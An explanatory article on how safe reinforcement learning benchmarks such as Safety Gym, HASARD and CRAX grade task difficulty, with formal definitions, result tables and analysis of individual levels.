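# Difficulty levels and built-in curricula in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

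## What safe reinforcement learning benchmarks measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which grows whenever the agent does something the designers define as unsafe, and sets a limit on that number. Researchers compare algorithms for safe learning on benchmarks, which are collections of simulated tasks with fixed rules for training and scoring. Several benchmarks offer every task at more than one difficulty level. Some researchers also train agents on the levels from easy to hard, as a curriculum.

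The common set-up owes much to Safety Gym, a benchmark that OpenAI released in November 2019. The Safety Gym paper, *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), proposed that the field keep reward and cost separate and treat safety as a constraint. Two later benchmarks follow this pattern. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presented six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom, and *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presented eight tasks in a physics simulator. Both benchmarks have three levels per task, with Level 1 the easiest, and published results for every level.

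### One task, from reward to budget

In CRAX's Point Goal, a small ball-shaped robot moves around a walled arena that contains goal regions and hazards. At every step the agent receives 62 numbers, mostly lidar and compass readings, and outputs two numbers that move the ball. The policy, here a small neural network, turns the readings into actions, and training adjusts that network. An episode is one run through the task. In Point Goal it lasts 1,000 steps, and a new goal position appears whenever the agent reaches a goal, so the agent collects as many goals as it can in that time.

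The reward at step t has one part for getting closer to a goal and one part for arriving:

rₜ = a (xₜ₋₁ − xₜ) + b nₜ

Here xₜ is the distance to the goal, nₜ is the number of goals reached at that step, and a and b are fixed weights. At Level 1 the robot can roll through hazards, and each one adds a cost proportional to max(0, 1 − y/ρ), where y is the distance to the hazard's centre and ρ is its radius. The cost therefore rises from almost zero near the hazard's edge to its maximum at the centre.

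The cost budget d is the largest average cost per episode at which a policy still counts as safe, and CRAX sets it to 25. An agent that ignores cost drives through hazards between goals. Tomilin and colleagues plot an example in which such an agent reached 33 goals in an episode, while an agent trained with the budget went around most of the hazards and reached 31. Over many runs, the agent that ignored cost averaged a reward of 36.6 at a cost of 100.4, four times the budget, while the agent trained with the budget averaged 33.2 at a cost of 24.8.

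### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal model of this situation is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function and the budget. The aim is to find the policy π that solves

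maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] and C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ]. In words: among all policies whose expected total cost stays within the budget, find the one with the highest expected total reward. The factor γ, just below 1, makes later steps count for less.

The constraint applies to the average cost per episode. A policy satisfies a budget of 25 if half of its episodes have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 50, twice the budget. Some formulations instead limit the probability of exceeding the budget, but HASARD and CRAX both use the average by default.

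Discounting can greatly change a policy's total cost. With the γ = 0.99 that CRAX uses for training, a policy that incurs a cost of 0.25 at every step has a discounted total of about 25, but an undiscounted total of 250 over 1,000 steps. Tomilin and colleagues define the CMDP with discounting but report undiscounted sums per episode, and call a policy safe when its undiscounted cost stays below 25. Safety Gym's evaluation also uses undiscounted sums.

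Ray and colleagues object to subtracting a weighted cost from the reward to get a single number to maximise, because nobody can work out in advance which weight will produce the safety level they want. If the weight is too small, the agent remains unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that a fixed weight does nothing to keep the agent within its limits during training, even if the final policy turns out well. HASARD illustrates the first problem. In Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and should avoid poisonous ones, Tomilin and colleagues tried several fixed weights at Level 1. A weight of 0.1 gave a cost of about 50 per episode. At a weight of 2.0, the agent stopped collecting anything, so it had almost no cost and no reward.

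### How the compared algorithms treat cost

Both benchmarks use proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the reference algorithm. PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and it limits how much the policy can change in one update. It ignores cost, so it gives a rough idea of the reward available to an agent with no safety limit. PPOCost is PPO with the cost subtracted from the reward at a fixed weight, which is 1.0 in the main experiments of both benchmarks.

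PPOLag replaces the fixed weight with a learned one, the Lagrange multiplier λ. As Ray and colleagues explain, the constrained problem is equivalent to

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of V(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

The algorithm improves the policy by steps that increase this expression and adjusts λ by steps that decrease it. The derivative with respect to λ is −(C(π) − d), so a downward step of size α gives the update

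λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + α (Cₖ − d))

where Cₖ is the average episode cost measured at update k. If the budget is 25 and the agent incurs 100, λ rises by 75α. If the agent incurs 15, λ falls by 10α. The floor at zero prevents the penalty from turning into a reward for unsafe behaviour.

This rule tends to overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that λ adds up all past excess cost, which control engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while cost is over the budget, so it peaks just as cost returns to the budget. The penalty then pushes cost well below the budget, λ shrinks, and cost climbs again. Their remedy, PPOPID, adds a term proportional to the current excess and a term for how fast the excess is changing, so the penalty eases off as soon as cost starts to fall. CRAX's training records fit this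 account, since PPOPID exceeded the budget by less than PPOLag on every Level 1 task where either of them exceeded it.

PPOSauté, based on *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations. The budget starts at d and shrinks with every cost, and once it drops below zero the agent receives a penalty in place of its normal reward. The goal is stricter than the CMDP's because every episode should stay within the budget. In CRAX, the method is very sensitive to the discount it applies to the budget. In a parameter sweep on Point Goal, a discount of 0.99 led to a cost of 94, while 0.999 led to a cost of 0.2 and a slightly negative reward.

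CRAX describes P3O as also using a penalty coefficient, but increasing it step by step while the agent is over budget, without the Lagrangian update. The HASARD paper describes P3O as PPO combined with off-policy corrections (adjustments for data that an older policy collected) and a second clipping rule. The two benchmarks' P3O results may therefore come from slightly different algorithms.

Only CRAX includes the last two. FOCOPS maximizes reward within a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move in one update, while bounding the expected cost. CRPO has no penalty weight. It takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the budget, and a step to reduce cost otherwise.

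### Why two numbers need a rule

Each trained policy ends up with an average reward and an average cost. These are CRAX's results for Point Goal at Level 1:

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Below 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 | no |
| PPOCost | 27.1 | 10.2 | yes |
| PPOLag | 34.3 | 24.9 | yes |
| PPOPID | 34.0 | 24.9 | yes |
| PPOSauté | 33.9 | 94.0 | no |
| P3O | 33.6 | 25.2 | no |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | no |
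| CRPO | 33.2 | 24.8 | yes |

PPOLag gets a higher reward than PPOCost but incurs more than twice the cost, so these results alone don't determine which policy is better. Ray and colleagues suggest ranking any policy within the cost budget above any policy outside it. If two policies are both within the budget after equal amounts of training, one ranks higher if it has a higher reward or a lower average cost over all of training, and is no worse on the other measure. These rules still leave some pairs unranked. HASARD and CRAX use a simpler rule to mark their best results. They choose the highest reward among the policies within the budget and give no credit for staying further below it.

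On Point Goal, that rule ranks PPOLag first. FOCOPS has the highest reward in the table, higher even than PPO's, but its cost is 0.1 over the limit. With ten training runs, the uncertainty on this task is around 5 per cent of the average, or more than one unit for a cost of 25. The difference between 24.9 and 25.1 is well within the noise, but it determines the ranking. A sharp threshold has this effect wherever algorithms aim for the limit itself, as most of these do.

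### The protocols of HASARD and CRAX

HASARD's agents receive first-person camera images and must infer distances and hidden objects from them. The tasks include carrying weapons without overloading, firing rockets at enemies without hitting neutral creatures, and climbing down a cave without hard falls. CRAX's agents normally receive readings from their own bodies and sensors, with images as an option. Besides three navigation tasks, CRAX has a humanoid that must keep to a speed limit, another that must walk under a low ceiling, a six-legged spider that must keep some of its feet off the ground, a two-legged walker on a path with hazard zones, and a robot arm that must reach past hazards.

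| | HASARD | CRAX |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 6 | 8 |
| Default input | first-person image | body and sensor readings |
| Steps per episode | 2,100 | 200 to 2,000, by task |
| Algorithms, including PPO | 6 | 8 |
| Training per run | 500 million steps | 500 million steps |
| Seeds | 5 | 10 |
| Budget | set for each task | 25 on every task |
| Reported result | average of the last ten data points | average of 128 evaluation episodes |

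An environment step is one action by the agent and the simulator's response. A seed is the number that fixes the randomness of one training run. Researchers average over several seeds because the same algorithm can do well in one run and badly in the next. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on all Level 1 tasks and measured how the half-width of the 95 per cent confidence interval, as a share of the average score, changed with the number of seeds. It was about 90 per cent with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. With ten seeds, it ranged from about 5 per cent on the easiest tasks to 30 per cent on the hardest. Using few seeds can also make results look more certain than they are. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

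CRAX makes this many runs practical by keeping both simulation and learning on a GPU, where it reaches about a million steps per second on some tasks. The full evaluation took two weeks on one GPU. The designers estimate that the same work would take close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. HASARD is slower than CRAX, at roughly two hours per run.

### What the levels are for

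Ray and colleagues graded Safety Gym's tasks by difficulty so that researchers could try out ideas quickly on the simplest tasks before moving on to the hardest. The lowest level has no hazards, so a researcher can check whether an agent learns the task before adding the safety problem.

Tomilin and colleagues give two reasons for the difficulty levels in CRAX. A benchmark should have a lenient setting for comparing and analysing existing algorithms, and be hard enough to stay relevant as algorithms improve. They therefore designed the lowest level so that most current methods can learn a reasonable policy, and the highest to leave plenty of room for improvement. The HASARD paper gives only the second reason, that its three levels should keep the benchmark challenging for future methods.

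A third use of difficulty levels is to train an agent on them in sequence. Ray and colleagues suggested training an agent on Level 1 of a Safety Gym task and then moving it to Level 2, to see how quickly it adapts to new safety requirements. The HASARD and CRAX teams used their levels as a built-in curriculum, training an agent on Levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn and carrying over the learned parameters. Both teams report gains on some tasks, though other CRAX tasks showed none.

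These uses place different demands on the levels. A level for comparing today's algorithms must be easy enough for most of them to learn something and hard enough for their scores to differ. A level meant for future algorithms can be one that every current algorithm fails. In a curriculum, what an agent learns at one level, including how to stay within the budget, must still be useful at the next. Meeting the other two demands doesn't ensure this. For example, a new kind of hazard at Level 3 could leave a lot of room for better algorithms but make the habits from Level 1 useless or even harmful. Neither team mentions training agents on the levels in order when it explains how it designed them.

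## How designers make one level harder than another

Safety Gym offers each task at Levels 0, 1 and 2. A user picks one of three robots, one of three tasks and a level, so there are 27 combinations. The documentation for OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives these contents for the levels:

| Task | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: drive to a goal | no constraint | hazards, and one vase that carries no cost | more hazards and vases |
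| Button: press the right button | no constraint | hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons | more hazards and gremlins, and wrong buttons |
| Push: push a box to a goal | no constraint | hazards, and one pillar that carries no cost | more hazards and pillars |

Hazards are areas the robot should not enter. Vases are fragile objects it should not touch or move, pillars are large solid cylinders, and gremlins are objects that move around. Moving from Level 0 to Level 1 introduces the safety problem, and moving to Level 2 makes it more severe.

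Level 1 includes a vase that the robot can hit without penalty, which is possible because Safety Gym treats an object and its cost as separate settings. The vase is probably there because the robot has a separate set of lidar readings for each type of object. With one vase already present at Level 1, a policy can move to Level 2 without new inputs, which suits the transfer experiment that Ray and colleagues proposed.

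People have counted these levels differently. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* mentions two levels of difficulty per task, presumably leaving out Level 0 because it has no constraint. HASARD's comparison of safety benchmarks lists Safety Gym as having no difficulty levels, but its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, as having them. The entry for Safety Gym is a mistake, since Safety-Gymnasium took its scheme of levels from Safety Gym.

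*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept Safety Gym's tasks and numbering and added new robots and tasks. In the code in its *Task Example*, Level 1 of Goal has eight hazards and a harmless vase, and Level 2 adds to the Level 1 definition. Safety-Gymnasium's Push task has two hazards and one pillar at Level 1, and four of each at Level 2.

Several of the new tasks in Safety-Gymnasium follow the same pattern. *Race* has no cost at Level 0, while at Level 1 the robot must keep off the grass and away from objects at the roadside. In *Multi Goal*, where several robots share an arena, Level 1 adds hazards and requires the robots to avoid colliding with each other. *Formula One* is an exception because touching the walls already has a cost at Level 0, so researchers can't use that level as a test without constraints.

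The Goal levels also differ in size. Safety-Gymnasium places the robot and objects in a square that extends 1 unit from the centre in each direction at Level 0, 1.5 units at Level 1 and 2 units at Level 2. A larger arena has room for more obstacles, but it also lengthens the average trip between goals.

### Task difficulty and constraint difficulty

Designers can make a level harder by lengthening the trip or adding hazards. A longer trip slows down every agent, including one that ignores safety, but an extra hazard that the robot can drive through makes the level harder only for an agent that is trying to stay safe.

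We can state this distinction exactly using a constrained Markov decision process. Let V* be the highest expected reward any policy can reach when cost is ignored, and V_d the highest any policy can reach within the cost budget d.

A change makes the task harder if it lowers V*, the highest return an agent can get when it ignores the constraint. It makes the constraint harder if it increases V* − V_d, where V_d is the highest return within the cost limit d, because that difference is the reward an agent must give up to be safe. Some changes do both. At Level 0 of Safety Gym, the difference is zero because nothing has a cost.

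Published results give rough estimates of these values, which nobody can compute exactly for benchmark tasks. The reward of unconstrained PPO is used to estimate V*, and the best reward among policies within the budget is used to estimate V_d. Both estimates depend on how well the algorithms learn. If a good safe policy exists but is hard to find, the results can look the same as if none existed.

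Results from Ji and colleagues suggest that the Goal levels in Safety-Gymnasium differ mainly in constraint difficulty. With the Car robot, PPO reached a reward of 32.6 at Level 1 and 31.6 at Level 2, while its cost rose from 59 to 216. Among the safe learning algorithms that kept cost within the limit of 25, the best reward fell from 18.5 to 3.3. The estimated loss of reward from meeting the limit therefore doubled, from 14 to 28. PPO's reward also changed by about 5 per cent or less with the Point, Doggo and Ant robots. Only the Racecar showed a larger drop, from 11.3 to 9.6. Level 2's bigger arena seems to have had little effect on most robots, perhaps because the reward for approaching a goal grows with the length of the trip.

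### CRAX's levels as numbers

Every CRAX level has a constraint. Tomilin and colleagues state that each task varies "a single dominant parameter" across its three levels, and they publish the parameter's values. The last column below applies the definitions above and is not part of their table.

| Task | What changes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | What gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Reach | hazards in the workspace | 4 | 7 | 10 | constraint |
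| Walker Pathway | largest gap between hazards | 6 m | 4 m | 2 m | constraint |
| Point Goal | pass-through + solid hazards | 12 + 0 | 8 + 8 | 12 + 8 | both |
| Point Push | speed of the goal | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | both |
| Humanoid Velocity | speed limit, relative to a reference speed | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | constraint |
| Humanoid Height | highest permitted centre of mass | 1.30 m | 1.15 m | 1.00 m | constraint |
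| Spider Lift | feet that must stay off the ground | 2 | 3 | 4 | constraint |
| Point Circle | boundary; hazards | ±1.125; 0 | ±1.05; 1 | ±0.975; 2 | constraint |

### More hazards and moving targets

Reacher Reach is the clearest example of raising difficulty by adding hazards. A two-link robot arm must bring its tip to a target, and it incurs a cost whenever any part of it is over a hazard. The hazards are flat, so they don't block the arm. PPO's reward was 206, 204 and 206 at the three levels, as expected if the extra hazards don't change the task for an agent that ignores them.

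In Walker Pathway, the hazards lie along a path and the robot must time its steps to avoid them. The cost grows with the square of how far a foot goes into a hazard, reaching its maximum at the centre. When the gaps between hazards are up to 6 metres, the robot can often take several ordinary steps before the next one, but when they are at most 2 metres, it has to plan its foot placement almost all the time.

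Solid hazards affect the task as well, because the robot has to drive around them whether or not it is trained to limit cost. Point Goal has none at Level 1 and eight at each of the higher levels. PPO's reward fell from 36.6 to 30.0 and then to 25.7 as the level increased.

The harder levels of Point Push keep the hazards the same but make the goal move, so the robot must predict where the goal will be when the block arrives. This changes the task, and PPO's reward dropped from 64.5 to 54.6 and 49.5. Its cost also doubled, from 228 to 461, probably because a robot chasing a moving goal crosses more hazards. Making the task harder can therefore make the constraint harder to satisfy.

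HASARD's Remedy Rush changes both sides of the problem at once. The numbers of health vials and harmful items move in opposite directions:

| Remedy Rush | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health vials | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful items | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Share of items that are harmful | 57% | 75% | 89% |

The total number of items rises only from 70 to 90, but the mix changes a great deal. Higher levels have fewer vials, which makes the task harder because even a reckless agent has to search longer for reward. They also have more harmful items, which leaves fewer safe routes to the remaining vials and makes the constraint harder to satisfy. The higher levels also have periods of darkness.

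### Stricter rules

A designer can make a level harder by changing what counts as unsafe, for example by lowering a speed limit, while leaving the environment unchanged. This changes which steps incur a cost, but not the cost budget, which is the total cost allowed per episode.

In Humanoid Velocity, Tomilin and colleagues set the speed limit relative to the speed that an unconstrained robot with the same body reaches. The Level 1 limit is 1.41 metres per second for the humanoid, 0.74 for a one-legged hopper and 3.21 for a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. A single limit for all three would be either too high to constrain the hopper or very strict for the runner.

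The Level 1 limit of 1.0 times the reference speed is a serious constraint for a well-trained agent. On Humanoid Velocity at Level 1, PPO averaged a cost of 1,153 per episode, against a budget of 25. Speed varies from step to step, so a robot whose average speed equals the limit will exceed it about half the time. PPO may also have learned to run faster than the reference. This seems to have happened with the Ant robot in Safety-Gymnasium, where Ji and colleagues report that PPO's cost was 944 per episode under the same limit as in CRAX, 2.62 metres per second. The Level 3 limit is probably much less than half the speed a well-trained agent could reach.

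Velocity also shows that PPO's reward can be a noisy estimate of task difficulty. Only the speed limit changes between levels, and PPO does not take the limit into account, so its average reward should be about the same at each level. The averages were 5,376, 5,966 and 2,583.

Harder levels of Humanoid Height set a lower limit on the height of the robot's centre of mass. The cost grows smoothly as the centre of mass rises above that limit, so a robot that crouches slightly too little incurs only a small cost. In the default form of Velocity, by contrast, every step above the limit incurs the same cost, however small the excess.

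Spider Lift bans certain feet from touching the ground. The six-legged robot can use four feet at Level 1, three at Level 2 and two at Level 3. These steps are unlikely to be equally hard. A robot can stand still on three feet if its centre of mass is above the triangle between them. With only the two middle feet on the ground there is no triangle, so the robot has to learn the new motor skill of balancing by moving. PPO, which can use all six legs, still earned 15.6 at Level 3, compared with 16.8 at Level 1. None of the algorithms that stayed within the budget earned more than 0.1.

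### New mechanics

HASARD often makes a level harder by adding new elements. In Armament Burden, the weapon-carrying task, Level 1 takes place on an open map. Level 2 adds obstacles, and Level 3 adds decoy items and pits of acid.

The additions require different skills. Obstacles make routes longer and harder to find, even for an agent that ignores its load. Decoys require the agent to tell useful items from useless ones, and a mistake can affect both its reward and the weight it carries. Acid pits are a danger unrelated to weight, so an agent that learned to limit its load at Level 1 has not learned to avoid them. If an agent does badly at Level 3, the score alone won't show whether it got lost, picked up the wrong items or fell into a pit.

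Darkness in Remedy Rush is also a new mechanic. The items stay where they were, but the agent has to remember or guess what is in front of it. A policy that reacts only to the current image may do well at Level 1 but have no way to cope when the image goes dark.

In Collateral Damage, the agent fires rockets at enemies and should spare neutral creatures. The task and the constraint are hard to separate because reward and cost both depend on where a rocket lands. Faster enemies would make the agent miss more often, and some of the missed shots would hit neutral creatures. Adding neutral creatures would mainly make the constraint harder to satisfy, but an agent that waited for a clear shot would also kill fewer enemies.

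Even when levels differ by a single number, raising that number from zero can introduce a new mechanic. In Point Push, the goal stands still at Level 1 and moves at Level 2, so the agent must learn to predict its movement. Level 3 only makes the goal move faster. The first solid hazards in Point Goal and the first hazard in Point Circle also introduce new mechanics.

### What the agent sees and what it can do

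Designers can also make a problem harder for the agent by changing its input. CRAX can give the agent images from a camera on the robot or from one outside it, and the choice of input is separate from the level. On the Level 1 versions of Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle, Tomilin and colleagues trained four algorithms with each kind of input. All four earned less reward from the robot's own camera than from sensor readings, and even less from the outside camera. The safe learning algorithms also had more trouble staying within the budget. On the other five tasks, no algorithm, including PPO, learned a useful policy from images.

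All these runs had the same layout, goals and costs. By the definitions above, V* might be unchanged for an agent that could extract everything it needs from the images. In practice, poor information made both the task and the constraint harder, because an agent that can't judge its distance to a goal is also bad at judging its distance to a hazard.

A higher level can also give the robot more information. In Safety-Gymnasium's Race task, the robot gets 16 lidar numbers for the goal at Level 0, and another 16 for hazards at Level 1. It needs these to avoid hazards, but a neural network built for Level 0 has no inputs for the extra numbers, so a researcher would have to change the network before continuing its training at Level 1.

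Changing the agent's actions usually means changing its body. CRAX's Goal task accepts the Point robot, which needs 2 numbers per action, the four-legged Ant with 8, the Spider with 12 and the humanoid with 17. The ball-shaped Point robot rolls, while the others have to learn to walk before they can reach a goal or avoid a hazard. This mainly makes the task harder, but it also affects safety, because a robot that stumbles may fall into a hazard it was trying to avoid. In OpenAI's reference runs for Safety Gym, PPO trained for 10 million steps with the Point and Car robots and for 100 million with the legged Doggo robot.

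Safety Gym and CRAX keep the choice of robot separate from the level, so "Level 2" results for different robots can come from very different problems. Spider Lift comes closest to changing the available actions between levels. The robot can still move all six legs, but the rule assigns a cost to some of those movements.

### Procedurally generated levels

A level can be procedurally generated, meaning that a program creates a new layout from random numbers and the designer controls the program's settings. Safety Gym's levels work this way by default. At the start of an episode, the program first places any objects that have fixed positions, then puts the others at random points in the permitted area, keeping a minimum distance around each one. If an object doesn't fit, the program tries another position. If that keeps failing, it discards the layout and starts again, and after a set number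 of failed layouts it stops with an error.

This procedure limits how much harder a designer can make a level by adding objects, because the program may find no valid layout if the arena is too crowded. That may be one reason Safety-Gymnasium enlarges the Goal arena as it adds obstacles. But the larger area also spreads the obstacles out. The Level 2 arena has 16/9 times the area of the Level 1 arena, so it would need about fourteen hazards to match the density of eight at Level 1.

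Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* uses procedurally generated levels to test whether an agent can complete its main task without side effects, which are changes to the rest of the world that the task doesn't require. Its world is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which simple rules determine whether each cell lives or dies. Safety Gym's designers list particular unsafe events, but in SafeLife almost anything the agent disturbs could matter, and the disturbance can spread as the cells follow their rules.

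SafeLife has adjustable difficulty instead of a small set of hand-built maps. Weights & Biases' *Measuring Safety in Reinforcement Learning* lists difficulty, safety constraints and game dynamics as things researchers can tune. These correspond roughly to the task, the constraint and the mechanics of the world. For example, a researcher could make the constraint harder to satisfy, with little effect on the main task, by putting more fragile patterns near the agent's route.

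Random layouts make it harder for an agent to succeed by memorising one map, but they also mean that a level's difficulty is an average over its layouts. A Level 2 layout in Safety Gym might have all its hazards in one corner and be easier than a Level 1 layout with hazards between the robot and the goal. Users can switch off the randomisation and keep one layout for all episodes, but the results then depend on how hard that layout is.

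### One change or several

CRAX's description of a single dominant parameter is accurate for most of its tasks. Point Goal and Point Circle are exceptions.

In Point Goal, the number of pass-through hazards goes from 12 to 8 and back to 12, while solid hazards appear at Level 2. The goals also become smaller at higher levels. At Level 3, some hazards are cubes, and the cost is the same everywhere inside a cube instead of fading towards the edge. A robot that has learned to clip the edges of hazards would incur little cost at Level 1 but the full amount when it clips a cube.

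These changes can have opposite effects. PPO's cost on Point Goal fell slightly between Levels 1 and 2, from 100.4 to 97.3, although the total number of hazards rose from 12 to 16. Having fewer hazards to drive through probably offset the cost of collisions with the solid ones. The drop in PPO's reward has at least two possible causes: the robot had to drive around solid hazards, and its goals were smaller.

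In Point Circle, the robot earns reward for moving fast around a circle, and the boundary of the permitted area lies inside that circle. The published values show the boundary shrinking a little at each level, from 1.125 to 1.05 to 0.975. However, Level 1 has a boundary in the x direction only, while the higher levels have one in both directions. Some geometry shows how much this matters. The three values are 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 times 1.5, which suggests that the target circle has a radius of 1.5. At Level 1, the fraction of that circle outside the boundary is then

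(2/π) arccos(1.125 / 1.5) ≈ 0.46

Level 2 puts the entire circle out of bounds because it sets boundaries at 1.05 in both directions, and every point on the circle has an x or y coordinate of at least 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06 in absolute value. Moving only the Level 1 boundary to 1.05 would have raised the fraction of the circle out of bounds to 0.51. PPO's costs of 45, 99 and 99 fit this calculation well, and its reward stayed at about 127 throughout. A safe robot can follow the target circle for about half of each lap at Level 1, but has to find a tighter loop at Level 2.

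The same geometry can be used to estimate roughly how much the boundary should reduce the reward. The reward is proportional to the robot's speed around the centre, divided by 1 plus its distance from the target circle. A loop with a radius of 1.05 is 0.45 units from the target, so a robot following it at PPO's speed would earn about 127/1.45 ≈ 88. CRPO, the best algorithm within the budget at Level 2, earned 88.4. At Level 3, a loop with a radius of 0.975 should still earn about 83, but the best reward within the budget was only 57.7. The smaller boundary accounts for little of that drop. The second hazard may have made a fast loop impossible, or the algorithms may have failed to find one.

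This kind of reasoning is possible because Point Circle is simple and its designers published the settings. It would be much harder for Armament Burden, where obstacles, decoys and acid pits each affect the agent's route and load. Results are easier to explain when levels differ in only one number. If an algorithm handles seven hazards in Reacher Reach but not ten, the number of hazards is the obvious cause.

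The drawback of varying one number is that it may test the same skill repeatedly. An algorithm that can handle ten flat hazards hasn't shown that it can remember where they are in the dark or avoid a danger it has never encountered. Robots outside a simulator will face several difficulties at once, and HASARD's highest levels are closer to those conditions. These levels test whether an agent can cope with the combination, but they don't reveal which difficulty caused a failure.

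Researchers can help separate the causes of difficulty by building the missing versions themselves. Remedy Rush changes the number of vials, the number of harmful items and the lighting. If each had only its easiest and hardest setting, there would be eight combinations, and the benchmark uses two of them, as Levels 1 and 3. Training on Level 3 with the lights on would show how much of the difficulty comes from darkness. For Point Circle, a version with Level 2's boundary and no hazard would separate the effects of the boundary and the hazard. Safety Gym and CRAX both let users change task settings, so these tests mainly require more training runs.

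## Checking that a higher level is harder

Designers who label a task Level 3 are predicting that it will be harder for agents than Level 2. To test that prediction, researchers first need a measure of difficulty. Several are available, and they can give different results for the same task.

### Ways to measure difficulty

The simplest measure of difficulty is the score of a reference algorithm trained in the same way at every level. In HASARD's Collateral Damage, unconstrained PPO's reward fell from 78.6 to 53.6 to 34.9 as the level rose. The other five algorithms also earned less at each higher level. This is good evidence that the levels are in the right order, at least for methods built on PPO. However, the measure is fair only if the levels offer similar amounts of reward, and some levels don't.

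Another measure is the share of training runs that succeed. The researcher has to define success, for example as a cost within the budget and a reward above some minimum, so that an agent can't pass by standing still. The success rate can distinguish between outcomes that produce the same average reward. On CRAX's Spider Lift, PPOPID's average reward was 15.4 at Level 1 and 10.2 at Level 2. The lower average could mean that every Level 2 run learned a slower walk, or that two thirds of the runs walked as well as before and the rest never learned to walk.

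A third option is to count the environment steps an algorithm needs to reach a fixed score, but this count is sensitive to the software. The CRAX team trained PPOLag on the same speed-limit task for the Ant robot in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium. PPOLag ended with a reward near 3,000 in both, but took about 1.0 million steps to get there in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The two setups differed in contact physics, network sizes and the handling of actions. A doubling of steps between two levels is therefore evidence that the higher level is harder only if everything else stays the same. The count is also undefined for a level on which the algorithm never reaches the score.

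The gap between unconstrained and safe reward, V* − V_d, measures the difficulty of the constraint, but it shrinks when there is less reward to lose. In Collateral Damage, PPOPID kept its cost near 5 at every level, and the gap between its reward and PPO's narrowed from 35 to 26 to 20. PPOPID's reward also fell from 55 to 51 to 42 per cent of PPO's, so the constraint got harder even though the gap shrank.

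Both versions of this comparison fail when the reference algorithm learns badly. At Level 2 of Armament Burden, PPO earned a reward of 4.2 at a cost of 100, while PPOCost earned 7.6 at a cost of 6. The best safe policy can't earn more reward than the best policy overall, so PPO must have failed to find a much better policy. An overloaded agent moves slowly, and the cost signal may have helped PPOCost learn this sooner.

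Human performance can be used to check difficulty without depending on any learning algorithm. This suits HASARD, since people can play Doom, but it is of little use for a humanoid task in which a person would have to set 17 joint torques at every step. People and agents also struggle with different things. In the dark levels of Remedy Rush, the agent can pick up night vision goggles that tint the whole scene green. Tomilin and colleagues note that a human player may find this a minor change, while it significantly affects an agent that learns from images.

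### Precipice Plunge: a deeper cave pays more

In Precipice Plunge, HASARD's cave task, the cost is the health the agent loses in falls. PPO's reward doubled between Level 1 and Level 3, so judging difficulty by reward would make the hardest level look like the easiest.

| Precipice Plunge | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's reward | 243.4 | 324.7 | 487.2 |
| Descent implied by that reward, in map units | 4,868 | 6,494 | 9,743 |
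| PPOPID's reward | 231.5 | 162.2 | 54.0 |
| PPOPID's share of PPO's reward | 95% | 50% | 11% |

The reward formula explains most of this. With z as the agent's height, the reward at step t is

rₜ = 0.05 × max(0, zₜ₋₁ − zₜ)

so the agent earns 0.05 for each unit it descends. Dividing PPO's reward by 0.05 gives the distances in the table.

The terrain also changes between levels. Level 1 has a winding staircase that leads down in steps of 24 units. The higher levels replace it with rows of pillars at irregular heights, each row well below the last. The HASARD paper gives two values for the drop between rows at Level 2, 192 units in its description and 128 in its list of settings. The description and the settings both give 192 for Level 3. The rewards support 128 for Level 2, because PPO earned 1.50 times as much at Level 3 as at Level 2, which is the ratio of 192 to 128. With a 128-unit drop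 at Level 2, both scores correspond to a descent of about 51 rows. If four Level 1 steps take up the space of one row, the drops per row at the three levels are 96, 128 and 192, and PPO's rewards match those proportions to within 0.1%.

PPO's cost at Level 1 supports the same conclusion. A fall costs 0.1 health for each unit beyond the first 96, so a single fall of 4,868 units would cost 477, close to the published cost of 475.6. PPO almost certainly jumped from the top to the bottom, and Tomilin and colleagues show a heatmap in which it does. Its reward therefore measures the depth of the cave, which is greater at higher levels.

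A safe agent can walk down the Level 1 staircase without any damage. At Level 2, an agent that drops one row of average height loses 3.2 health and earns a reward of 6.4. At Level 3, it loses 9.6 and earns 9.6. An agent that kept taking such drops until it had lost 50 health would earn 100 at Level 2 and 50 at Level 3. PPOPID earned 162 at Level 2, with a cost of 51, and 54 at Level 3, with a cost of 50. Because the heights are irregular, a careful agent can look for smaller drops. PPOPID seems to have found them at Level 2 but hardly at all at Level 3, where the pillars also move up and down.

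Those moving pillars could be a loophole. The formula deducts nothing when the agent rises, so an agent could stand on a pillar and collect reward each time the pillar sank, without getting any deeper overall. PPO's Level 3 score is consistent with the cave's depth alone, so PPO probably didn't do this, but a future algorithm might.

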